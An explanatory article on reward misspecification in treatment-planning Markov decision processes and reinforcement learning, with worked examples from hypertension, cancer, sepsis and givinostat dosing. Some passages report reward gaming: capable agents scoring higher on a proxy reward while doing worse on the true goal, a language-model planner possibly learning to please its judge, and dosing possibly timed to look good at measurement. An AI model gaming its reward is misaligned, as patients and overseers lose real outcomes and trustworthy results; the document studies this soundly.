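# Reward misspecification in medical treatment planning: fixed reward coefficients and distributions over rewards

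## Treatment planning as a Markov decision process

Treating a chronic disease takes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which later ones are made. A person with high blood pressure may start one drug at fifty, add a second at fifty-five and still have a stroke at sixty. Researchers in operations research and machine learning write software that computes a plan for the whole series. The software compares plans using a reward function, a formula that puts considerations such as length of life, side effects and tumour size on one numerical scale. It recommends the plan with the highest expected total reward.

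Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward that a treatment planning system optimises and what is good for the patient. It is separate from bad prediction. A system can predict every patient's risk of a heart attack correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment, because its reward penalises a side effect too little, or by an amount that suits most patients but not the one being treated.

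The usual mathematical model for treatment planning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents repeated decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. *Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases*, by Steimle and Denton, describes MDPs that address when a patient with HIV should start antiretroviral drugs and when someone with liver failure should accept an organ from a living donor. The liver model measures all rewards in days of life. Each day of waiting earns one day, and a transplant earns the number of days the patient can then expect to live. Most treatment problems are more complicated because the drug that prolongs life also makes it slightly worse.

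### The parts, in a model of blood-pressure treatment

In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) built an MDP for Black and White Americans aged 50 to 54 who have never had a heart attack or stroke, about 16.7 million people. Their main interest was an algorithm that evens out results among similar patients, but the underlying MDP has a common design and is small enough to understand in full. Decisions occur once a year.

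The state contains all the information the next decision may depend on. Here it combines the patient's risk profile with one of ten health conditions: healthy; living with a past heart attack, a past stroke or both; having survived a heart attack or a stroke this year; three causes of death; and a "dead" state that nobody leaves. In a Markov process, the next state may depend only on the present state and the action taken, so the state has to include any history that matters. This is why a past stroke is a separate condition.

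Each of the 21 actions is a treatment intensity, defined by how many drugs a patient takes at half dose and how many at full dose, with zero to five drugs in total. The model ignores drug class on the grounds that the number of standard doses accounts for most of the fall in blood pressure.

The transition model gives the probability of each possible state next year under each treatment. Chen and Marrero build theirs from published sources. A risk equation estimates a patient's yearly chance of a cardiovascular event from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and they attribute 70% of that chance to heart attack and 30% to stroke. One full-dose drug lowers the chance of a heart attack by 13% and of a stroke by 21%; a half dose lowers them by 7% and 14%. A past event raises the odds of another, and the probability of death from other causes comes from national mortality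 figures. Because these probabilities are set separately for every patient, each patient has their own MDP, with the same states and actions as the rest of the cohort.

The reward for a year is a quality-of-life weight minus a penalty for medication. The weight depends on the patient's health condition, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), so the unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The penalty is 0.001 for a drug at half dose and 0.002 at full dose. A penalty of 0.002 is only about eighteen hours per year, but the yearly benefits are small too. For someone with a 1% yearly risk of a cardiovascular event, the percentages above imply that one full-dose drug prevents about 1.5 events in every thousand years of taking it, while the penalty adds up to 2 QALYs. The drug is therefore worth taking only if each event it prevents would have taken away more than about 1.3 QALYs.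 The penalty is the same for every patient, although risk, mortality and life expectancy all vary between patients in this model.

The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. Chen and Marrero set it at 0.97, which Steimle and Denton describe as the common choice in health economics. At that value, a QALY ten years away counts for about 0.74 of a QALY today, and one 23 years away counts for about half. This matters for prevention, where the patient bears the penalty now and gets most of the benefit decades later.

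A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a treatment to each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards that a patient can expect to collect under it:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward in year t, and E is the average over the possible courses of the patient's health. A patient who lived forever in perfect health and took no drugs would collect 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33.3 QALYs, so the sum is finite even without a final year. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest return.

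### Why the return splits into facts and prices

The hypertension reward adds up separate quantities, and it helps to pull them apart. Let q be the quality-of-life weight of the patient's condition, h the number of half-dose drugs and f the number of full-dose drugs. These are the reward features, collected in a list φ(s, a) = (q, h, f) that depends on the state s and the action a. The numbers that weight them against each other are the reward coefficients, w = (1, −0.001, −0.002). Multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding gives the reward:

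r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = q − 0.001h − 0.002f

Now put this into the return. The coefficients are the same every year and in every possible future, so they come out in front of both the sum and the average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The feature totals μ(π) list the expected discounted sum of each feature under policy π. For blood pressure, the three totals are quality-weighted years before any deduction for drugs, years of half-dose drugs, and years of full-dose drugs.

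A linear reward can represent nonlinear effects because each feature can be any function of state and action. For example, a clinician who thinks the fifth pill is worse than the first can add a feature for it. Each health condition can also have its own feature, equal to 1 in a year when the patient is in that condition and 0 otherwise. The quality-of-life weights are then coefficients too, and can be doubted for the same reasons as the medication penalty.

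The identity separates the feature totals from the coefficients. The feature totals are medical predictions, such as years of healthy life and years on pills, and they depend only on the policy, the transition model and the discount factor. The coefficients do not affect which totals are achievable; they determine only which achievable totals score highest.

Suppose a patient has three policies available, with invented numbers for the totals and full-dose drugs only.

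| Policy | Quality-weighted years | Drug-years | Return at penalty 0.0005 | Return at penalty 0.002 | Return at penalty 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 17.00 | 0 | 17.00 | 17.00 | **17.00** |
| One drug | 17.06 | 20 | 17.05 | **17.02** | 16.98 |
| Three drugs | 17.10 | 60 | **17.07** | 16.98 | 16.86 |

The three right-hand columns use the same medical predictions, but a different plan has the highest return in each. Two doctors can disagree about how to treat this patient while agreeing on all the facts. Only the ratios between coefficients matter, because multiplying every coefficient by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. The coefficients are therefore exchange rates, such as how many years on a drug are worth one year of good health.

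Steimle and Denton plot this trade-off for patients with type 2 diabetes. Their reward combines the years a patient lives before a first heart-disease event or stroke with the yearly cost of drugs, and a coefficient β puts a dollar value on a year of life. They solve the MDP for a range of β values. When β is zero, the best policy never starts treatment. As β rises, the policy starts more drugs, and the patient gains event-free years at greater expense. The solutions trace a curve of the best achievable trade-offs, and choosing β means choosing a point on that curve.

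Steimle and Denton repeat the exercise with three different equations for cardiovascular risk, and each gives a different curve because it changes the transition model. Under all three, the American guidelines of the time fall short of the curve, meaning that some other policy gives more event-free years for the same drug cost. If the risk equations are right, no positive β makes those guidelines the best choice. An argument over treatment can therefore be about where the curve lies, which is an empirical question, or about where on the curve a patient should be, which can't be settled by collecting more data on blood pressure.

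The curve also explains why a small change in the reward coefficients can abruptly change the recommended treatment. If policies may randomise between treatments, the achievable totals form a convex shape with flat sides, and the highest score always occurs at a corner. Small changes in the coefficients often leave the recommendation at the same corner, but a further small change can move it to the next one, where a patient might be prescribed three drugs instead of one.

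### Planning with a model, and learning from records

When the transition model is known and the lists of states and actions are finite, a computer can find the best policy exactly. Trying every rule is hopeless, since even a policy that depended only on the six living conditions could take 21⁶ forms, about 86 million. The standard shortcut is the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

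V*(s) is the best expected return achievable from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to state s′ after action a. To find V*(s), the computer chooses the action that maximizes the expected sum of this year's reward and the discounted best return from the patient's next state. If the plan has a final year, the computer solves that year first and works backwards.

Chen and Marrero take an intermediate approach, using their MDP only as a simulator. They generate 42 artificial histories for each patient, and their algorithm learns from these without direct access to the MDP's probabilities. They acknowledge that errors in the simulator can carry over into the policy.

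The other approach, offline reinforcement learning, learns from hospital records instead of a simulator. Oh, Lee and Park (2022), in *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning*, used electronic health records to recommend one, two or three blood-pressure drugs. In their survey *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) say the offline approach avoids the ethical and practical problems of experimenting on patients. But the records cover only what doctors did. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that because doctors seldom leave severely ill patients untreated, the records may contain no case from which an algorithm could learn that withholding treatment does harm.

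Off-policy evaluation uses records of treatment given under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. One method gives more weight to recorded cases that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. When the two policies differ a lot, a few cases get most of the weight and the estimate becomes very noisy.

Neither route supplies the reward coefficients. Hospital records list laboratory results, doses and deaths but not rewards, so a person has to add them. The consequences of the chosen coefficients are easier to check with a trusted model, because a researcher can compute μ(π) for any policy and rescore it under as many coefficients as she likes. With records alone, μ(π) is an estimate, so a bad score could come from the coefficients or from the data.

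### Where the coefficients come from

Chen and Marrero took their quality-of-life weights from a 2019 cost-effectiveness study of statins, their medication penalties from two earlier papers on blood-pressure treatment, and their discount factor from a reference book on health economics. Modellers normally reuse numbers from earlier work, and a figure can pass through several papers before it reaches the software.

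Some of these numbers are based on surveys. *Cost-Effectiveness of Pharmacist Prescribing for Managing Hypertension in the United States* uses a published catalogue based on EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. The catalogue lists values of 0.867 for life without cardiovascular or end-stage kidney disease, 0.725 for life after a heart attack and 0.694 for life after a stroke. Combined with Chen and Marrero's penalty, these values make the loss from one year lived after a stroke equal to the loss from more than 86 years of taking a full-dose drug, a trade-off that few patients would recognise as their own or know whether to object to.

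The medication penalty is less well founded, and modellers disagree about whether to include one. The main analysis in *Cost‐effectiveness of statins for primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, which concerns people living with HIV, assumes that taking a daily statin does not reduce quality of life. With a penalty of 0.00384 QALYs a year, less than Chen and Marrero use for two full-dose drugs, both statins in the study did more harm than good. In *Cost-effectiveness of antihypertensive deprescribing in primary care*, which models people aged 80 and over, a larger penalty for blood-pressure drugs would likewise have changed the result, making stopping one drug the preferred strategy.

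Models that include costs also need a monetary value for a QALY. Steimle and Denton give $50,000 and $100,000 as common values and add that the right figure is disputed. It depends partly on whether the modeller takes the perspective of the patient, the insurer or society. Where no published table exists, a clinician or the author of a simulator picks the numbers. One well-known sepsis system, for example, uses +100 for survival and −100 for death. The cancer model in *Finding Optimal Cancer Treatment using Markov Decision Process to Improve Overall Health* (2020) also uses hand-picked rewards, and the best treatment depends heavily on which rewards are chosen.

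A reward can be wrong because it lacks a feature. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, study a model similar to the hypertension model, with the same discount factor. Its reward also subtracts medication burden from quality of life, but has no feature for the nuisance of changing drugs. When Song and Marrero always chose the highest-scoring option from their lists of acceptable treatments, patients switched drug combinations about four times in ten years. When they chose for continuity instead, patients switched 1.6 fewer times and lost 0.0023 QALYs, less than a day of healthy life. Many patients would accept that trade, but a system that optimised the reward alone would never offer it.

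A reward can also have the right features and the wrong coefficients. The risk is greatest when the system uses a point estimate, a single set of reward coefficients treated as if it were known to be right. Song and Marrero's mathematics allows for uncertain rewards, but their main hypertension study uses a single number for the burden of taking a given combination of drugs. This is a useful example because they handle other uncertainty so carefully. They let future blood pressure and cholesterol vary, with a typical range for systolic blood pressure in the tenth year of about 44 mmHg either side of the forecast. They then look for treatment options that would lose a patient no more than 0.03 QALYs whichever forecast comes true. Among adults with more than one treatment open to them, 93.6% had a plan that offered real choices and met this limit, while plans built on the central forecast alone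 met it for 0.2%.

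## How hand-chosen reward coefficients change the recommended treatment

In published treatment models, different sensible choices of reward coefficients often lead to different treatments, so using a single set can do harm. When researchers solved a model again with another coefficient, or reduced a penalty because they disliked the first result, the recommended treatment, dose or number of cycles changed for the same kind of patient.

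### Tumour control against side effects

Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, built a small cancer model in which a single number, c, sets the trade-off. The state records side effects φ and tumour progression τ, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 10 on either scale means that the patient has died, and a tumour score of 0 means remission. Over three treatment periods, the clinician chooses between an aggressive treatment that a patient can have only once, a milder treatment with no such limit, and surveillance, which means watching the tumour without treating it. The reward comes at the end of the last period:

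r(φ, τ) = c(100 − φ²) + (1 − c)(100 − τ²)

A larger c puts more weight on avoiding side effects. Because the terms are squared, each further step towards death is penalized more than the one before. Maass and Kim picked this form to fit clinical intuition. They gave both terms equal weight in their main case (c = 1/2), then solved the model again with c = 1/3 and c = 2/3. With c = 1/3, the best policy used treatment instead of surveillance in more states and used the aggressive treatment more often.

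Readers can check this by hand for one patient because the model's transition probabilities are simple. The aggressive treatment shrinks the tumour by one step with probability 0.7 and worsens side effects by one step with probability 0.6. For the milder treatment, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Under surveillance, side effects improve by one step with probability 0.6, but the tumour grows by one step with probability 0.7.

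Suppose a patient enters the last period with side effects at 5 and the tumour at 7, and has not yet had the aggressive treatment. Shrinking the tumour from 7 to 6 raises the tumour term by 49 − 36 = 13 points before weighting. On average, the aggressive treatment therefore gains 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 tumour points and loses 0.6 × (36 − 25) = 6.6 side-effect points. The table below adds the same calculations for the other options and shows the best option for each c in bold.

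| Option | Tumour points | Side-effect points | Total at c = 1/3 | Total at c = 1/2 | Total at c = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | +9.1 | −6.6 | **+3.87** | +1.25 | −1.37 |
| Milder treatment | +7.8 | −4.4 | +3.73 | **+1.70** | −0.33 |
| Surveillance | −10.5 | +5.4 | −5.20 | −2.55 | **+0.10** |

The best treatment for this patient depends on c. It is the aggressive treatment when c is below about 0.37, the milder treatment when c is between about 0.37 and 0.65, and surveillance when c is above about 0.65. These thresholds are the values of c at which two options tie. If one option gains A more tumour points than another and loses B more side-effect points, they tie at c = A/(A + B). As with the blood-pressure drugs, better data can improve the estimates of A and B but cannot determine c.

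The recommended treatment also depends on the shape and timing of the reward. When Maass and Kim replaced the squares with cubes, the policy chose more surveillance for patients with severe side effects and more aggressive treatment for patients with advanced tumours. When they added a reward for low side effects after every period, the policy did not use the aggressive treatment until the last period. A similar reward for tumour control made the policy use that treatment more often in every period.

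### The price of a dose

A model that doesn't measure side effects can put a price on the drug instead. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing*, did this with a simulator of low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The simulator predicts only the diameter of the tumour. Their software decided when to give 50 simulated patients a cycle of chemotherapy, and it learned from this reward:

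R = (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) − p × dose

D is the mean tumour diameter, and the dose is a fraction of full strength. The reward at the end of the trial adds ten times the total fall in diameter. After some initial runs, Yauney and Shah chose a penalty p of 0, 1 or 5 for the drug temozolomide, and 0, 1 or 10 for PCV, a more toxic combination of three drugs. The table gives the results when all patients had to follow the same schedule at full strength.

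| Treatment | Penalty p | Cycles given | Average fall in tumour diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temozolomide | 0 | 29 of 30 | 62% |
| Temozolomide | 1 | 9 of 30 | 54% |
| Temozolomide | 5 | 5 of 30 | 46% |
| PCV | 0 | 6 of 6 | 19% |
| PCV | 1 | 4 of 6 | 13% |
| PCV | 10 | 3 of 6 | 8% |

With no penalty, the software nearly reproduced the schedules of real clinical trials, which gave every available cycle. A penalty of 1 removed 20 of the 29 temozolomide cycles. Whether patients would be better off without those 20 cycles depends on how much harm the cycles do, but the simulator doesn't model toxicity, so the penalty is only an assumption about that harm.

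The averages also hide some bad outcomes. Under the larger temozolomide penalty, one patient's tumour grew by 6%, although the trial schedule would have shrunk it by 70%. When the software could set each patient's treatment separately and vary the dose strength, tumour diameter fell by an average of only 7% under the same penalty.

A given penalty is also hard to interpret. Yauney and Shah describe p as the fall in diameter that makes one cycle worthwhile. That holds for the immediate reward, but the final reward adds ten points for every millimetre of shrinkage that lasts to the end of the trial. The real threshold is therefore lower than p suggests, and a clinician who approved "a penalty of 5" would probably not know what threshold she had agreed to.

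### A penalty that its designers softened

De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, planned doses of givinostat, a drug for polycythemia vera. In this chronic blood cancer, the bone marrow makes too many cells. Treatment aims to bring platelets, white blood cells and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that consists of red cells) into their target ranges. Too much of the drug pushes platelets or white cells dangerously low. For each of the three measurements, a 28-day cycle earns this reward:

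10 × (level at the end of the cycle) + 7 × (share of days in range) + 5 × (trend)

Each bracket holds a score from 0 to 1, so a perfect cycle earns 22 points per measurement and 66 in total. De Carlo and colleagues fixed the weights by design, giving the most weight to the end-of-cycle level because doctors use it to adjust the dose.

De Carlo and colleagues kept the weights at 10, 7 and 5 throughout but changed the rule for severe toxicity. At first, a cycle that ended with severely low platelets or white cells earned zero, however good the other scores were. The software had to learn one dosing rule for 98 varied simulated patients. Under this reward it learned to keep doses low, and too few patients reached all three targets. The researchers then removed the zero rule, so that a toxic cycle lost points only on the measurement that had fallen too low. The other two measurements could still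 earn up to 44 of the 66 points.

With the softer reward, the software started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day, compared with 100 mg in the protocol for a planned phase III trial. De Carlo and colleagues tested both on ten new simulated populations. With the software, 77% of patients reached all three targets, compared with 83% under the trial protocol, and 40% had severe toxicity at least once, compared with 14%. Softening the penalty had raised the software's response rate, as intended, but it was still slightly lower than the protocol's.

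The strict zero rule worked well when De Carlo and colleagues trained separate software for each simulated patient, using the original reward. In that experiment, 93% of patients reached all targets and none had severe toxicity. But it assumed that each patient's response to the drug was known exactly, so the software could give a high dose only to those who would tolerate it. A rule for a whole population has to set doses without that information, so the toxicity penalty determines how many patients get too little of the drug so that others avoid getting too much.

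### Equal weights are also a choice

Giving every criterion the same weight looks like a way to avoid the problem. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, took this approach with a language model that recommends a first treatment for colon cancer. They built the training and test cases from the records of 950 patients. The model has five turns to look up facts about a patient and make a recommendation. A second language model, the judge, then compares its work with what the patient's own oncologist did. The judge gives scores from 0 to 5 for information gathering, choice of treatment and reasoning, and the reward combines them:

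(information + treatment + reasoning)/15 − 0.2 × (format error) − 0.4 × (no recommendation in time)

The three scores have equal weight, but the penalties also need weights. A format error lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as a three-point drop in score, such as from 5 to 2 on the choice of treatment.

The training algorithm also changes the effective weights. Chen and colleagues compared two algorithms that learn by comparing eight attempts at the same case. GRPO adds up each attempt's scores and penalties, then compares the totals. GDPO rescales each score by how much it varies across the eight attempts before adding them. This rescaling cancels the 0.2 and 0.4 coefficients and gives more influence to any criterion on which the attempts barely differ. Both methods weight the criteria equally in some sense, but they reward different behaviour.

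On 34 test cases, the model trained with GRPO averaged 4.6 queries per case and a reward of 0.54, while the model trained with GDPO averaged 11.3 queries and a reward of 0.60. Chen and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so part of this gap may be due to chance.

### Rewarding survival alone, or progress along the way

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the most studied treatment problem in this field. Doctors in intensive care choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Most software for choosing these doses learns from hospital records and makes a new decision every four hours. The AI Clinician, a 2018 system, uses rewards that later studies often copied: +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no reward before the outcome.

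Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this reward ignores deterioration along the way. It also makes learning difficult, because a single number at the end has to divide credit among many earlier doses. Other researchers therefore add intermediate rewards. One widely used version combines SOFA, a score for organ failure that runs from 0 to 24, with blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen:

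r = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is above 0 and unchanged) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Survival adds 15 at the end and death subtracts 15. The tanh function limits the effect of large changes. With these coefficients, a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half of the organ failure scale. It seems unlikely that anyone chose this ratio on purpose.

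Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation*, measured how intermediate rewards affect the recommended treatment. They trained a neural network to give each patient state a risk score d, from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death, and used d in the reward instead of SOFA. The final reward was −15 for death and up to +15 for survival, with less for patients who left at high risk. A small intermediate reward added 0.375 times any fall in d at each step and subtracted 0.375 times any rise. A larger version used 3.75 and added a penalty for each step that left the patient at high risk.

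The table gives the share of patient states in which each policy recommended no treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues trained several networks for each reward and combined them by averaging either their estimates of future reward or their recommended actions.

| Source of decisions | Averaged estimates | Averaged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 65.0% | 52.7% |
| Small intermediate reward | 26.4% | 18.3% |
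| Larger intermediate reward | 32.2% | 28.6% |

Clinicians gave no treatment in 27.8% of states. With only a final reward, the software recommended no treatment far more often, regardless of how the networks were combined.

Adding small intermediate rewards to the survival-only reward reduced the untreated share from 65% to 26%, probably because of how the software learns. With limited records and a reward only at the end, it can't identify which doses helped, and intermediate rewards give it an earlier signal. A disagreement about values is a less likely explanation, because the two rewards rank outcomes in almost the same order. Over a whole hospital stay, the intermediate rewards largely cancel out, because each rise in d offsets the reward from an earlier fall. They can change a patient's total by at most 0.375 points, while death and full recovery are 30 points apart. Reward coefficients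 can therefore change the treatment by changing what the software learns, even when they barely change the goal.

The match with clinicians does not prove that the intermediate rewards are better, and Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim they are. They point out that off-policy evaluation scores policies under one fixed reward, so it cannot show which of several policies trained on different rewards is better. A researcher could still score all of them on survival alone, but such evaluations are not very reliable in sepsis research.

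Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, covering ten policies, three rewards and several evaluation methods. One reward uses NEWS2, an early-warning score hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Under this reward, a common off-policy evaluation method gave random dosing a score of −3.84, better than the doctors' actual decisions (−4.39) and three of the four reinforcement learning policies (−4.10 to −5.83). Random dosing is surely no better than the judgement of intensive care doctors, so the evaluation must be wrong. A second method ranked always giving the maximum dose near the top, although the first had ranked it below the doctors' decisions.

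The learned policies generally beat the simple ones under the survival-only reward. The best algorithm also changed with the reward. One reinforcement learning method won most often under NEWS2 and another under survival alone, while a model that imitated doctors beat them all under the SOFA reward. If a study had reported only one of these rewards, its choice of reward would have determined which of the three methods looked best.

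Researchers still use survival-only rewards. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) gave +100 for survival and 0 otherwise. They varied the time between decisions from one hour to eight but kept the training discount factor at 0.99 per step, which changed the discounted value of the reward. Over an 80-hour stay, survival at the end was worth about 45 points with one-hour steps and more than 90 with eight-hour steps.

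### Wrong coefficients, missing features and failing proxies

The blood-pressure models discussed earlier have wrong coefficients and missing features. The cancer and sepsis cases have both problems and also use proxies that fail. Each problem needs a different fix.

The NEWS2 reward gives too little weight to death. At every four-hour step it subtracts the patient's early-warning score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it subtracts 1 more if the patient dies. Without discounting, a patient who spends 18 steps at a score of 0.25 and survives gets a total of −4.5, while a patient who dies after three steps at 0.8 gets −3.4. The reward therefore ranks this death above the other patient's survival. Luo and colleagues say that this design removes the need to tune weights between the parts of the reward, but it still sets the weight on death at 1. A larger penalty for death would fix the problem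 without a new feature.

Changing the coefficients can't properly make up for a missing feature. Maass and Kim's model treats death from side effects as just the last step on the side-effect scale. For example, a patient might be in the last period with side effects at 9 and the tumour at 8. Under surveillance, this patient cannot die before the period ends, because the tumour can reach 9 at most. The milder treatment has a 40% chance of pushing side effects to 10, which means death. With equal weights, the model still recommends the milder treatment, because it gains 0.7 points on average while surveillance loses 0.85. Death subtracts only the last 19 points of the side-effect term, or 9.5 after weighting, and the reward still includes credit for a smaller tumour when the patient dies.

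Raising c above 0.54 would switch this patient to surveillance. It would also take treatment away from a patient with side effects at 5 and the tumour at 4, who is in no danger of dying during the period. The model needs a separate feature for being alive. Maass and Kim offer their rewards as illustrations, and their method could include such a feature. Yauney and Shah's simulator has a similar gap, but filling it would require modelling toxicity before adding a new term to the reward.

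The remaining fault concerns proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal. A proxy may track the goal well across ordinary treatment plans but stop tracking it once software searches for the highest-scoring plans. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early, and that a reward for taking medication as prescribed can be high even when the medication doesn't help.

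Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this problem in four simulated environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one, software dosed insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, learning from a reward that measured health risk while the true reward measured cost to the patient. Across the environments, more capable software often scored higher on the reward it learned from and lower on the true one. A reward that seems safe with a weak algorithm may therefore fail with a stronger one. The diabetes case also shows that the faults can overlap, since the software's reward left out cost.

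The colon cancer planner could have the same weakness. Its reward is a language model's judgment of how well a plan agrees with one oncologist's recorded decision, and it does not include patient outcomes. Four oncologists who worked through the 34 test cases under the same rules averaged 0.57, while the model trained with GDPO averaged 0.60. Chen and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so more scores from it could not show whether the model plans treatment better than the oncologists or has only learned to produce plans that this judge scores highly.

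In a milder case, the givinostat study, De Carlo and colleagues added a reward bonus for patients who met all three targets in the eighth month, a main endpoint of the planned trial. Every simulated patient then met them. That could reflect better treatment, or doses timed to produce good results on the day of measurement. Researchers have to check outcomes that the reward leaves out to tell which.

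### Testing how far the treatment depends on the reward

Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward should be "a primary analysis rather than a minor ablation" (a side experiment that removes or changes one part of a system). If a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, Zhao thinks the study has found a flaw in its specification rather than a winning policy. Zhao also wants researchers to record who chose the objective and to report the range of conditions in which a policy stays acceptable. Letting a language model write the reward would not remove the need for this judgement.

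When the transition model is known, the analysis takes little computation. For the first patient in Maass and Kim's model, a researcher could report that the milder treatment is best for any c between 0.37 and 0.65. This range is much more useful to a doctor than hearing that the treatment is best at 0.5, because she may not know whether her patient's c is 0.5 or 0.55 but can probably tell whether it is above 0.65.

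Software that learns by trial and error takes longer to test because it must be retrained for each new set of coefficients. The population version of the givinostat software took 52 days to train on an eight-core computer. Trying ten other sets of coefficients, one after another, would take more than a year on the same machine. In studies that train software on hospital records, evaluation is also noisy.

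Some changes in the recommended treatment matter much more than others. At c = 1/3, the aggressive treatment scores only 0.13 points higher than the milder one on a 100-point scale, so confusing the two would hardly matter in the model. Choosing surveillance instead would lose about nine points. Both changes would count as warning signs under Zhao's test, since both alter the policy. A good sensitivity analysis should therefore report how much the patient would lose as well as where the recommendation changes.

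Some limits probably shouldn't be part of the reward at all. Zhao warns against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the software can still recommend an excluded treatment if the reward from its other effects is large enough. A rule that forbids certain doses outright prevents this. But someone then has to decide in advance which risks are never worth taking, and patients often accept serious risks in cancer treatment.

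In defence of hand-chosen coefficients, clinicians must choose some trade-off anyway. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy has weighed the tumour against the side effects, even if she never writes down a number. Yauney and Shah's results support this. Their software came closest to real trial schedules when doses carried no penalty, and they infer that the experts behind those schedules put shrinking the tumour ahead of giving less treatment. Writing the coefficients down at least lets other people find the mistakes, as with the exchange rate between lactate and organ failure.

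The reply justifies making a choice, but not making it once for everybody. A doctor can weigh toxicity against stronger treatment differently for the next patient, whereas software with fixed coefficients sets that trade-off in advance for all patients. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors also differ from one another, with some accepting more toxicity in return for stronger treatment even when their patients are similar.

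## Why one set of coefficients does not suit every patient

Two patients with the same diagnosis and test results can need different treatments. They may value the outcomes differently, which changes the reward coefficients. For example, one patient would accept months of nausea for a better chance of remission, and the other would not. They may also respond differently to treatment, which changes the transition model and therefore the feature totals. For example, the same dose may shrink one patient's tumour and barely affect the other's.

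*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a disease behaves the same way in every hospital but that treatment priorities vary. For example, one hospital may care most about how well a cancer drug works, while a palliative care team may care most about avoiding side effects.

An invented example with three regimens makes the distinction concrete. Each regimen has a total for benefit and a total for harm, and a single number w between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off:

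return = w × benefit − (1 − w) × harm

| Regimen | Benefit | Harm | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 8 | above 0.57 |
| Moderate | 7 | 4 | between 0.43 and 0.57 |
| Gentle | 3 | 1 | below 0.43 |

A patient with w = 0.5 should get the moderate regimen. If another patient has the same w but suffers twice the harm from every regimen, the returns become −3 for aggressive, −0.5 for moderate and 0.5 for gentle, so this patient should get the gentle regimen. A patient who responds normally but has w = 1/3 should also get the gentle regimen, because doubling every harm total has the same effect on the return as doubling the harm coefficient.

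Sharma and colleagues rely on this overlap when they use patients who are prone to side effects as an example of changed preferences. Treating extra side effects as a change in preferences works only if the extra harm is proportional across regimens. If a patient tolerates the moderate regimen normally but the aggressive one badly, no change of coefficients gives the right returns for all three regimens. The remedies also differ, because a doctor has to ask patients about their values but can measure their response to treatment.

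### Patients value outcomes differently

*Individual Trade-Offs Between Possible Benefits and Risks of Cancer Treatments* (Postmus, Richard and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 560 people with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Each person judged how much it would matter to improve each of three outcomes from the worst value in the survey to the best. The researchers converted each patient's answers into weights that add up to 1.

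| Outcome | Worst to best | Median weight | Middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer does not progress for a year | 50% to 90% | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Severe or life-threatening side effects | 80% to 20% | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Milder side effects for two months or more | 85% to 45% | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.18 |

For 58% of patients, controlling the cancer outweighed both kinds of side effect together. For the other 42% it did not.

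These weights imply very different trade-offs. If each percentage point within a range is worth the same, a patient with weights of 0.39 for cancer control and 0.44 for severe side effects would accept about 1.3 extra points of severe side-effect risk for one more point of cancer control. A patient with weights of 0.74 and 0.13 would accept more than eight. Both pairs use quartiles from the table, so neither describes an extreme patient.

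A designer could not have predicted the main weight, the one on cancer control, from a patient's medical record, because it did not vary with any of the characteristics Postmus and colleagues collected, including age, work, family and treatment history. The ranking of side effects was a little more predictable. The 56% who ranked severe side effects above milder ones were more likely to be younger, working and looking after dependants, and to have experienced severe side effects. Only about a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, so preferences may vary more or less among all myeloma patients than they did in this sample.

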